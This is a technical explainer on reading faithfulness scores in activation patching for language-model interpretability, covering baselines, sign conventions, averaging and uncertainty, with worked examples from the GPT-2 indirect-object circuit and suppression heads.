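# Faithfulness scores in activation patching: how to read near-zero values, negative values and large spread

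## What activation patching measures and how the score is computed

Researchers use activation patching to find which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. They run the model on one input, save some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), write them into a run on a different input, and measure how much the output changes. Papers often report the result as a ratio called a faithfulness score, where 1 usually means the model's normal behaviour and 0 means the behaviour is absent. Scores can also be near zero or negative, or have a standard deviation larger than their mean. The meaning of these results depends on which runs were used to compute the ratio.

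### The model and the sentence

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The models in this literature are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). All these intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

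The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. The task is therefore called indirect object identification, or IOI.

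The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference compares only these two tokens, so it can be high even though the right name's probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy on IOI for the same model, presumably because some third word can outrank both names.

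### Three runs and a ratio

A patching experiment needs three runs of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes them as follows.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the clean prompt, the Mary-and-John sentence above, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a corrupted prompt, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
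3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the output of a single attention head, the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The logit difference stays "Mary" minus "John" in all three runs, so it should come out positive on the clean prompt and negative on this corrupted one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes that pattern as the mark of a correctly functioning circuit, and treats the distance between the two values, the clean–corrupted gap, as the standard measure of how much signal there is to explain. The faithfulness score expresses the effect of the patch as a fraction of the gap:

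$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

In a made-up example, the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The numerator is 1 − (−2) = 3 and the denominator is 4 − (−2) = 6, so the score is 0.5, which means the patch restored half of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A patched value below −2 would give a negative score, and one above 4 would give a score above 1.

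The formula can use any output metric. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses the logit of the clean answer alone instead of a logit difference. Its score can therefore rise when a patch raises every answer's logit by the same amount, which would not change a logit difference.

"Faithfulness" can also refer to whether the reasons a model states match the computation behind its answer. That is a different quantity, even though Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) measure it with activation patching in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. They compare the patching effects behind an answer with those behind the explanation.

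### Denoising, noising and the choice of baseline

The experiment above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. In noising, the model runs on the clean prompt and the researcher overwrites some of its activations with corrupted ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes denoising as a test of whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it.

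The same formula serves both directions, but its ends swap roles. Suppose that noising one head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3. The score is (3 + 2)/6, or about 0.83, and the head accounts for the missing sixth. A head that does nothing for the task scores 0 under denoising and 1 under noising. A near-zero entry in a table of denoising results thus means that the patch changed nothing, while the same entry in a table of noising results means that the patch wiped out the behaviour. (Some papers report the drop instead of the remainder, which turns the scale round again.)

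Denoising and noising are not symmetric. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components, A and B, feeding a third that needs both. Denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the output. If either A or B is enough for the third component, denoising either one restores the output, and noising only one has no effect.

There are several ways to corrupt the prompt. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes the opposite answer correct. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses a third name instead, such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally probable, so the corrupted logit difference is near 0 rather than a value like −2. Other researchers don't use a matching second prompt. They set activations to zero (zero ablation), replace them with their average over a set of prompts (mean ablation),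 or add random noise to the input. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may not process properly. Averaging over sentences with three unrelated names removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. The term "corrupted baseline" covers all of these methods, and the choice among them can change the score considerably.

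### One component or a whole circuit

In a sweep over single components, Zhang and Nanda patch each attention head separately and score its individual effect. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the sweep produces 144 scores.

Patching can also test a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out the task. The researcher leaves the circuit intact and replaces everything outside it. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. They kept each head only at the token positions where it performs its function in the circuit, which amounts to about 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They mean-ablated all the other pairs and measured how much of the logit difference remained.

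Hanna and colleagues do the same with edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. In their procedure the model reads the clean prompt, and the input to each component $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output in the corrupted run, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. With every edge in the circuit this is simply the clean run. With none it is the corrupted run.

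The same score therefore means different things for a single component and for a whole circuit. A score of 0.1 may place one head out of 144 among the more important heads in the model, but a proposed circuit with that score reproduces little of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In one test, used in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the goal is a score of 0. The test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, so a higher score means that parts outside the circuit can still produce some of the behaviour.

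### Three versions of the score

The simplest version of the score does not subtract a baseline. Wang and colleagues defined the faithfulness of a circuit as the absolute difference between the full model's average logit difference and the circuit's. They found a value of 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's 3.56, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this percentage "logit difference recovered" and calculate it by dividing the ablated model's logit difference by the full model's. Zero on this scale means that the two names have equal logits, and a negative value means that "John" has a higher logit than "Mary". With the absolute difference, a lower score is better, so the IOI paper's faithfulness score of 0.1 for a simplified circuit is a good result.

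A second version subtracts the corrupted run's logit difference, as in the formula at the start. Hanna and colleagues use it for whole circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses it to define a circuit's faithfulness for a single pair of prompts, with the edges outside the circuit fixed at their corrupted activations. The best value is 1, and zero means that the patched run has the same logit difference as the corrupted run. If that difference is −2, a run scoring zero still puts "John" well ahead. A run with equal logits for the two names scores (0 + 2)/6, or 0.33, but its logit difference recovered would be 0. With a third-name corruption the two versions nearly agree, because the corrupted run's logit difference is close to zero. Citations don't reliably show which version a paper uses. For example, Wong and colleagues credit the baseline-subtracted formula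 to the IOI paper, which subtracts no baseline when it tests its own circuit.

The remaining version subtracts the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. Marks and colleagues compute

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average metric, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, with mean ablation throughout. They read $m(\varnothing)$ as the performance of a model that has information about the task but none about the particular input. Zero means that the circuit adds nothing to that. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted the formula because it gives both 0 and 1 a definite meaning, after observing that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc. If the ablation consists of patching in corrupted activations everywhere, the empty circuit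 is the corrupted run, and this version coincides with the previous one. Under mean ablation they part.

The table applies all three to the invented numbers, with an invented value of 0.25 for the empty circuit. It keeps the patched value at 1 for comparison, though in practice a different ablation would change that value too.

| Version | Calculation | Score | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
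| Logit difference recovered (Miller and colleagues) | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | "Mary" and "John" have equal logits |
| Corrupted run subtracted (Hanna and colleagues) | (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) | 0.50 | Same logit difference as the corrupted run |
| Empty circuit subtracted (Marks and colleagues) | (1 − 0.25) / (4 − 0.25) | 0.20 | Same logit difference as the fully ablated model |

Some results summarise the scores of circuits of different sizes. Mueller and colleagues plot the score against circuit size and report the area under the curve, for which higher is better, and the area between the curve and 1, for which 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition between circuit-finding methods, uses both measures.

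### The causal quantity behind the score

Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how a cause affects an outcome through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In the IOI experiment, the cause is the change of name in the prompt, the mediator is the patched component, and the outcome is the logit difference. Changing the prompt moves the logit difference by 4 − (−2) = 6, the total effect. Restoring one component while the prompt stays corrupted moves it by 1 − (−2) = 3, the indirect effect through that component. For a single component under denoising, the faithfulness score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Yeo and colleagues write both effects with probabilities instead of logits.

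Marks and colleagues define the indirect effect in the noising direction, for a metric $m$, a component $a$ and one pair of inputs:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" means that the researcher sets $a$ by hand to the value it takes on the other input. For the head whose noising lowered the logit difference from 4 to 3, the indirect effect is −1, even though the head helps. Marks and colleagues get positive numbers for helpful components because they define the metric as the other input's answer minus the clean one. The sign of a raw indirect effect therefore depends partly on the order of subtraction in the metric.

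The average indirect effect is the mean of the indirect effects over a distribution of prompt pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no claims about prompts outside that distribution.

The score for a data set depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Arora and colleagues average the numerators and the denominators over the data set and then divide, which gives a ratio of means. Wong and colleagues compute a score for each prompt and then average the scores, which gives a mean of ratios. Suppose one pair has a numerator of 3 and a denominator of 6, and another has a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 1. The ratio of means is 4/7, or 0.57, and the mean of ratios is (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. On real data, the IOI circuit's percentages came out substantially higher when Miller and colleagues switched from the ratio of means, which the IOI paper used,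 to the mean of ratios.

### Spread and uncertainty

Scores vary from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of a single prompt's score from the mean. Because it describes variation among the prompts, collecting more of them does not make it shrink.

The standard error measures how much the mean score would typically vary between fresh sets of prompts of the same size. For independent prompts, it equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, a mean score of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.08. The mean is then almost four standard errors above zero, even though the standard deviation is more than twice the mean.

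The bootstrap estimates the same kind of uncertainty by resampling. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random with replacement from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes the result. After a thousand or more repeats, the spread of the recomputed results estimates the standard error. The method is useful for a ratio of means, where the simple square-root formula does not apply. Each draw keeps a prompt's numerator and denominator together, and the researcher averages the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, as in the original calculation.

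## What the formula implies for zeros, signs and spread

The faithfulness score for one prompt pair is $s = y/g$, where $y$ is the patched value of the metric minus the corrupted value, and $g$ is the clean value minus the corrupted value. This formula limits what an odd score can mean. The examples below use invented numbers, with the logit difference as the metric, and are for denoising until noising comes up.

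### Scores of zero

For a single pair, the score is zero only when $y$ is zero. The patch may still have changed the output, since the logit difference stays the same when both names' logits shift by the same amount.

A score can also be close to zero because the gap is large. An effect of 0.3 logits gives a score of 0.3 when the gap is 1 logit and 0.03 when the gap is 10 logits.

An average score of zero can also result from positive and negative effects that cancel. Suppose the gap is 4 on every pair, and the patch moves the logit difference by +2 on half of them and by −2 on the other half. The scores are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. The scores of a component that does nothing would also average to zero, but they would have no spread.

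*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, avoids this cancellation by reporting the mean absolute change in a logit. For the logit difference in the example, this measure would be 2. But it doesn't show the direction of the effect. Small random effects also can't average out, so a component with no consistent role still gets a positive value.

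In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) corrupted IOI prompts in five ways for Mamba, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Each way changes the names at different positions, so they plotted the five sets of results separately instead of averaging across them.

### Negative scores and scores above 1

A faithfulness score is negative when its numerator and denominator have opposite signs. When the gap is positive, a negative score means the patch pushed the output away from the clean answer. Patching a component that normally suppresses the correct answer could have this effect.

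The gap can also be negative, when the logit difference is lower on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* mentions very rare cases of this and interprets them as prompts on which the full model is more likely to give the wrong answer. Whether a wrong answer produces a negative gap depends on the corruption. If the corrupted logit difference is near 0, as when the corruption uses a third name, a clean run that favours the wrong name makes the gap negative. But a clean value of −1 and a corrupted value of −5 give a gap of +4, even though the model gets the clean prompt wrong.

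If the clean value is −1 and the corrupted value is 1, the gap is −2. A patch that raises the logit difference from 1 to 2 shifts the output toward the correct name but scores −0.5, while a patch that lowers it from 1 to 0 scores +0.5. These signs are reasonable if the aim is to measure how closely the patched run follows the clean run, mistakes included, but misleading if a positive score is supposed to mean that the component helps with the task.

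A score exceeds 1 when $y$ has the same sign as the gap and is larger in magnitude. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that circuits can recover more than the full model's logit difference, and single patches can too. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They describe their score as normalised to the range from 0 to 1, but on one prompt pair it reached about 1.4 when they patched the residual stream at layers 24 and 25, meaning that the patched model favoured the short-term option more strongly than the clean model did. The overshoot was gone by layer 28.

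Some papers use a denominator that isn't meant as an upper bound. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides by the gain from a large patch, which restores the last token's activations after every layer. The paper calls this patch a reference rather than an upper bound.

In the number-comparison task of *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), even a score of exactly 1 has no special meaning. The clean prompt might ask for the maximum of 60 and 10, and the corrupted prompt for the maximum of 3 and 10. A successful patch carries over the position of the larger number, not the number itself, so the model answers 3. Hindupur and colleagues therefore compute the logit difference from the corrupted prompt's numbers, 3 and 10. The clean prompt contains no 3, so the clean run is not a natural target for this difference,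 and a patch that works perfectly need not score 1. They accept this and treat the denominator only as a rough scale.

### Sign conventions

Noising also complicates interpretation because researchers write its results in several ways. In the earlier example, noising a helpful head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3, and the corrupted value is −2.

| How the result is written | This head | A patch that changes nothing | A patch that brings the run down to the corrupted value |
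|---|---|---|---|
| (patched − corrupted) / gap | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| (clean − patched) / gap | 0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| (patched − clean) / gap | −0.17 | 0 | −1 |
| patched − clean, in logits | −1 | 0 | −6 |

In the last two rows, a helpful component should produce a negative number. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, uses clean minus patched, so 1.0 means the patch completely removes the model's preference.

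Sign conventions can differ within one paper. Rios-Sialer and colleagues define the general effect of a patch as the patched output minus the unpatched output, which is negative when noising does damage. Their normalised noising score is clean minus patched, which is positive when noising does damage. They also score the log-probability of the corrupted answer, with an extra minus sign in front of the fraction. On that scale, 0 is the corrupted run and −1 is full recovery of the clean run, so a reader who expects full recovery to be 1 would misread −1 as a harmful effect.

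*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* mostly reports unfaithfulness, the absolute value of 1 minus the score. This removes the sign, so an unfaithfulness of 3 could come from a score of −2 or 4.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso divide by the absolute value of the gap instead, because under the usual formula, searching for high scores on prompts the model gets wrong would make the model more wrong. With their version, a positive score always means that the patched run favours the correct name more than the corrupted run does. In the example with a clean value of −1 and a corrupted value of 1, raising the logit difference to 2 scores +0.5.

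The change also affects the clean run's score, because fully restoring clean behaviour now gives (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe a score of 1 as behaviour like the unpatched model's, but that holds only when the gap is positive. If 4% of the pairs in a data set had negative gaps, the unpatched model would average 0.92. Several of their plots show 1 minus the score, so that 0 stands for clean behaviour, but a patch that changes nothing would appear as 2 on a pair with a negative gap.

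Their absolute value makes sense in a search for components that support correct answers. It is a poor measure of faithfulness to the model, since it penalises a circuit for reproducing the model's mistakes.

### Two ways to average five pairs

Averaging adds problems that no single score has. Take five prompt pairs:

| Pair | Numerator $y$ | Gap $g$ | Score $y/g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
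| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −5 |
| Mean | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.30 |

The mean of ratios is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 3.55. The ratio of means is 1.1/1.8, or 0.61.

Now change the last gap from −0.1 to −0.05. The last score becomes −10, the mean of ratios falls to −0.70, and the standard deviation rises to 5.55. The ratio of means is still 0.61. The patch raises the logit difference on all five pairs, and yet the mean of ratios is negative. Had the last gap been +0.1, the mean of ratios would have been 2.30 and the ratio of means 0.60. (Dividing by the absolute gap, as in the Mamba study, would also give a mean of 2.30.)

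The ratio of means is more stable because it is a weighted average of the same scores, with each pair's gap as its weight:

$$\frac{\bar y}{\bar g} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, s_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

The first three pairs have weights of 44%, 33% and 22%. The last two have weights of 1.1% and −1.1%, so each adds about 0.06 to the result. In the mean of ratios, every pair has a weight of 20%, and the last two contribute +1 and −1.

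The two averages agree when the scores are uncorrelated with the gaps, as they are when all the gaps are equal. Otherwise they measure different things, and the ratio of means is not always the better choice. Suppose that a patch restores everything on 10 prompts with a gap of 9 each and nothing on 90 prompts with a gap of 1 each. The ratio of means is 90/180, or 0.50. The mean of ratios is 0.10, which better reflects how often the patch works, since it works on 10 of the 100 prompts.

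A paper should therefore state which average it used. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation, states that it averages the logits over all prompt pairs and then computes the fraction. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies models trained to predict a property of elliptic curves, gives the formula and adds that results are "averaged over 200 pairs", but that description doesn't specify whether the averaging came before or after computing the fraction.

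Another option is to drop the prompts with tiny gaps. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this for their normalised attribution scores, which estimate patching effects from gradients, and lost about 2% of their cases. Without pairs 4 and 5, both averages in the example are exactly 0.50. The drawbacks are that the result leaves out the half-logit effects on those two prompts and that the researcher has to choose a cut-off.

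The standard deviation can exceed the mean even when there are no tiny gaps. For example, nine scores of 0 and one of 1 have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.32. But scores between 0 and 1 can spread only so far. The square of such a score is never larger than the score, so if the mean is $m$, the variance is at most $m - m^2$. For a mean of 0.30, this limits the standard deviation to 0.46, or 0.51 with the usual correction for a sample of five. A reader who sees a standard deviation of 3.55 can therefore conclude that some scores lie outside the range, even if the paper reports only the mean and the standard deviation.

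### Why more prompts may not settle the average

A mean of ratios can remain unstable as you collect more data, even though more data usually stabilizes an average by reducing the influence of each value.

Suppose that one prompt in ten has a gap between −1 and 1, spread evenly over that range, and that the patch always adds 0.5 logits. Among 100 prompts, about 10 fall in the range, and the smallest gap is typically around 0.1 in size. That prompt scores about 5 or −5, which moves the mean by about 5/100, or 0.05. Among 10,000 prompts, about 1,000 fall in the range, and the smallest gap is typically around 0.001 in size. That prompt scores about 500 or −500, which moves the mean by about 500/10,000, or 0.05 again. The most extreme prompt therefore affects the mean about as much as it did with 100 prompts.

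With the same numbers, the theoretical mean doesn't exist. A score exceeds $K$ in absolute value only if the gap is smaller than $0.5/K$. For large $K$ the probability of that is $0.05/K$, so scores ten times as large are only ten times as rare. Scores between 10 and 100 therefore add as much to the expected absolute value as scores between 100 and 1,000, and the same is true for each further factor of ten, so the total is infinite. The variance, which depends on squared scores, is infinite too.

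Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that a ratio has neither an expected value nor a variance if its denominator is normally distributed. In the worst case, the numerator and denominator are independent and normal, each with an expected value of zero. The ratio then follows the Cauchy distribution, and the average of any number of such ratios has the same distribution as a single one, so averaging scores over a thousand prompts would be no more informative than using one prompt.

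Real data need not be this bad, because the argument assumes that gaps can fall arbitrarily close to zero and that the patch still has an effect when they do. If the patch restored about half of every gap, however small, the scores would stay near 0.5. Any finite set of prompts also has a finite mean, but a handful of prompts can determine it, and a new sample will contain a different handful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which deals with ratios of this kind in a study of misaligned models, says that "the point estimate gives no warning at all".

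An infinite variance also makes the usual standard error unreliable. For the five pairs, the standard error is the standard deviation of 3.55 divided by the square root of 5, or 1.59. It depends on the same two extreme scores as the mean, and it may not shrink as the sample grows.

### The standard error of the ratio of means

The ratio of means has an approximate standard error of its own, which comes from the delta method. The idea is to replace a curved function, here division, with a straight line near the observed averages, because the variance of a linear function is easy to calculate. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, derive the result for online experiments at Microsoft. For $N$ independent prompt pairs and a ratio of means $\hat R = \bar y/\bar g$, it is

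$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\bar g^{2}}\left(s_y^2 - 2\hat R\, s_{yg} + \hat R^2 s_g^2\right)$$

where $s_y^2$ and $s_g^2$ are the variances of the numerators and the gaps, and $s_{yg}$ is their covariance. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

The bracket is the variance of $y_i - \hat R g_i$, the difference between each numerator and the value expected from its gap and the overall score. If the patch restored the same fraction of every gap, this difference would be zero for every pair, and the standard error would also be zero. Across the five pairs, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.47. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ and by the average gap of 1.8 gives a standard error of 0.12.

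The average gap is in the denominator, so the standard error grows as the gap shrinks. Lowering each of the five gaps by 0.9, with the numerators unchanged, halves the average gap to 0.9 and doubles the ratio of means to 1.22. The standard error increases more than sixfold, from 0.12 to 0.77.

Part of the reason is visible in a simpler formula, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives for a numerator and denominator that are independent in large samples. In the present notation, with $\mu_y$ and $\mu_g$ for the true averages and $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$ for the true variances, the variance of the ratio of means is about

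$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\mu_g^2} + \frac{\mu_y^2\,\sigma_g^2}{\mu_g^4}\right)$$

Halving the average gap multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 16, so the standard error grows by a factor of between 2 and 4. It grows even more in the five-pair example, where the numerators rise with the gaps, because the covariance term cancels most of the variance at the original average gap but a smaller share after the shift.

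A model that performs a task poorly will usually have a small average gap. Its scores can then be larger and much less certain than a stronger model's, even if patching moves the logits by similar amounts in both.

The ratio of means, which averages before dividing, can still have a denominator near zero by chance, and Franz notes that it too has no expected value or variance when the averages are normally distributed. But unlike the individual gaps, the average gap becomes steadier as the number of prompts grows. With enough prompts, it stays safely away from zero unless its true value is zero.

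The delta method works only under that condition. In simulations by Deng and colleagues, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time with as few as 20 observations, but the average denominator was always more than four standard errors above zero. For the five pairs, the denominator is an average gap of 1.8 with a standard error of 0.80, so it is little more than two standard errors above zero. The delta-method standard error of 0.12 is therefore probably too small. Intervals designed for ratios can account for the uncertainty in the denominator.

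### Identical scores, different causes

Suppose a table lists a component with a mean of ratios of −0.50 and a standard deviation of 2.24 over five pairs. In four pairs, the patch adds 2 logits and the gap is 4, so the score is 0.5. The fifth pair scores −4.5.

The last pair could have a gap of −0.1 and a patch that adds 0.45 logits in favour of the correct answer, or a gap of 4 and a patch that pushes the logit difference 18 logits the wrong way. The first is a small helpful effect on a prompt where the model barely distinguishes clean from corrupted, and the second is a drastic failure. Every score is the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from the scores can tell them apart. The ratio of means uses the numerators and gaps instead, and is 0.53 in the first case and −0.50 in the second.

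Even a complete list of numerators and gaps can't show why a numerator is negative. The component may suppress the correct answer as part of its normal function, or the patch may have mixed clean and corrupted activations into a combination that never occurs in ordinary text and that later layers do not process properly. *reward-lens* warns that patching can create such unusual activations, especially when researchers set activations to zero. Separating the two explanations takes further interventions on the component itself.

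## Experiments on single components: suppression, backup and redundancy

Zero and negative scores can also result from how a component works. The best-studied cases come from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Two of its attention heads lower the correct name's logit, and several others start raising it when researchers disable the heads that normally do so.

### The negative name mover heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes through the model, to find the heads that affect the output directly rather than through other attention heads. For one head at a time, they replaced what it sent to the final logits with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the average logit difference, while replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised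 it.

The first three are the name mover heads. They attend mainly to "Mary", so they read from that position, and they raise the logit of the name they read. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also read names but lower their logits, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads. To check this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name. For every name mover head, that name was among the five tokens it raised most in over 95% of cases. With the sign of the output reversed, the figure was 98% for the negative heads and 12% for an average head.

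Such a head gets a negative score under denoising. Suppose it lowers the logit of whichever name is the answer by 1. In the clean run it lowers "Mary" and contributes −1 to the logit difference. In the corrupted run, where the answer is "John", it lowers "John" and contributes +1. Copying its clean activation into the corrupted run therefore changes the logit difference by −2. If the gap is 6, the score is −2/6 ≈ −0.33, ignoring any resulting changes in later layers. The minus sign indicates suppression here because the gap is positive and the real heads' effect holds on average over many prompts.

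Suppression heads also make the scores of whole circuits harder to interpret, because a circuit performs better without them. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with only half of the helpful components can seem to recover full performance if it omits all the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues' simplified circuit, which had no negative heads, came closer to the full model's logit difference than the circuit that included them.

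### Why probability can miss them

Zhang and Nanda denoised each head separately on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads. They detected both negative heads when they measured the logit difference, but missed one of them, 11.10, when they measured the probability of the correct name.

The reason is that a probability can't fall below zero. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head was detected only if it lowered the probability by at least 0.027, nearly all of what remained, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability in the corrupted run was 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability. They still detected both using the logit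 difference, which has no floor.

Noising should make a suppressor easier to detect from probabilities. It starts from the clean run, where the correct name has an average probability of 49%, and disabling a suppressor raises that probability.

### What the heads do in ordinary text

Head 10.7 lowers the correct answer's logit, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it is useful on ordinary text. Earlier parts of the model often predict that a word already in the text will occur again. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

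One experiment removed everything from the head's output except the copy suppression. The resulting shift in the model's predictions from their original values was compared with the shift from replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on a replica of GPT-2's training text.

The head has a negative score on IOI because the copied word it suppresses is the right answer in that task. The suppression is too weak to change the model's top prediction, and it improves predictions overall across the training text. The negative score therefore correctly describes the head's effect on IOI, but it doesn't show that the model would be better without the head.

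It is less clear why such heads develop. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, but this may be a side effect of suppressing copies.

### Late suppression in character counting

More recent studies look for suppression in tasks that models get wrong. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families (2 to 9 billion parameters) how many times a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. In most layers, a simple classifier trained on the models' activations recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time.

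Datta and colleagues then patched activations from clean prompts into prompts with a different word or letter. In Qwen2.5-3B, one late attention head had a consistently negative score of about −0.10 to −0.15. A small or negative denominator can't explain this, because they kept only pairs with a gap above 0.5.

The size of the score is harder to interpret because Datta and colleagues weighted each score by its own absolute value when averaging, which gives extreme scores more influence. If a head scored −0.15 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others, its ordinary mean would be −0.015, but its weighted mean would be −0.15.

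Most of their evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens instead. This method applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show what the model would predict at that point. They measured how far the wrong answer's probability exceeded the right one's on prompts the models got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this lead by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points.

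The wrong answer's lead can widen because the right answer loses probability or because the wrong one gains it. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost every question, so its last layers may promote "1" regardless of the word. The logit lens also involves no intervention. The patching experiment does, but on prompts where the clean run favored the right count, while the logit-lens figures come from prompts the model got wrong.

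### Competing mechanisms in bracket matching

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that fail at a task contain components that could solve it. They studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on lines of code that needed one to four closing brackets. All four GPT-2 models failed every four-bracket prompt. Individual heads nevertheless favoured the right number of brackets when read with the logit lens. One head in CodeLlama-7b was almost perfect on all four versions of the task, while the full model averaged 96%.

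Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Scaling ten heads in GPT-2 XL this way raised its accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. The model therefore already had a usable signal for the right answer, but other components outweighed it. Because the intervention strengthened the reliable heads rather than removing the interfering components, it doesn't show which components interfere or whether any of them would have a negative patching score.

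Many components in these models raise the logits of both right and wrong answers. For example, one neuron in CodeLlama-7b promotes both ")))" and "))))". If it promotes them about equally, patching it will hardly change their logit difference, so it will score near zero even though it is active.

The experiments also show that strengthening a component that matters for a task does not always improve performance. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy was about 100% when ten reliable heads were strengthened. Also strengthening five heads that act at earlier token positions reduced it to 4%, even though those heads had been important in a patching experiment.

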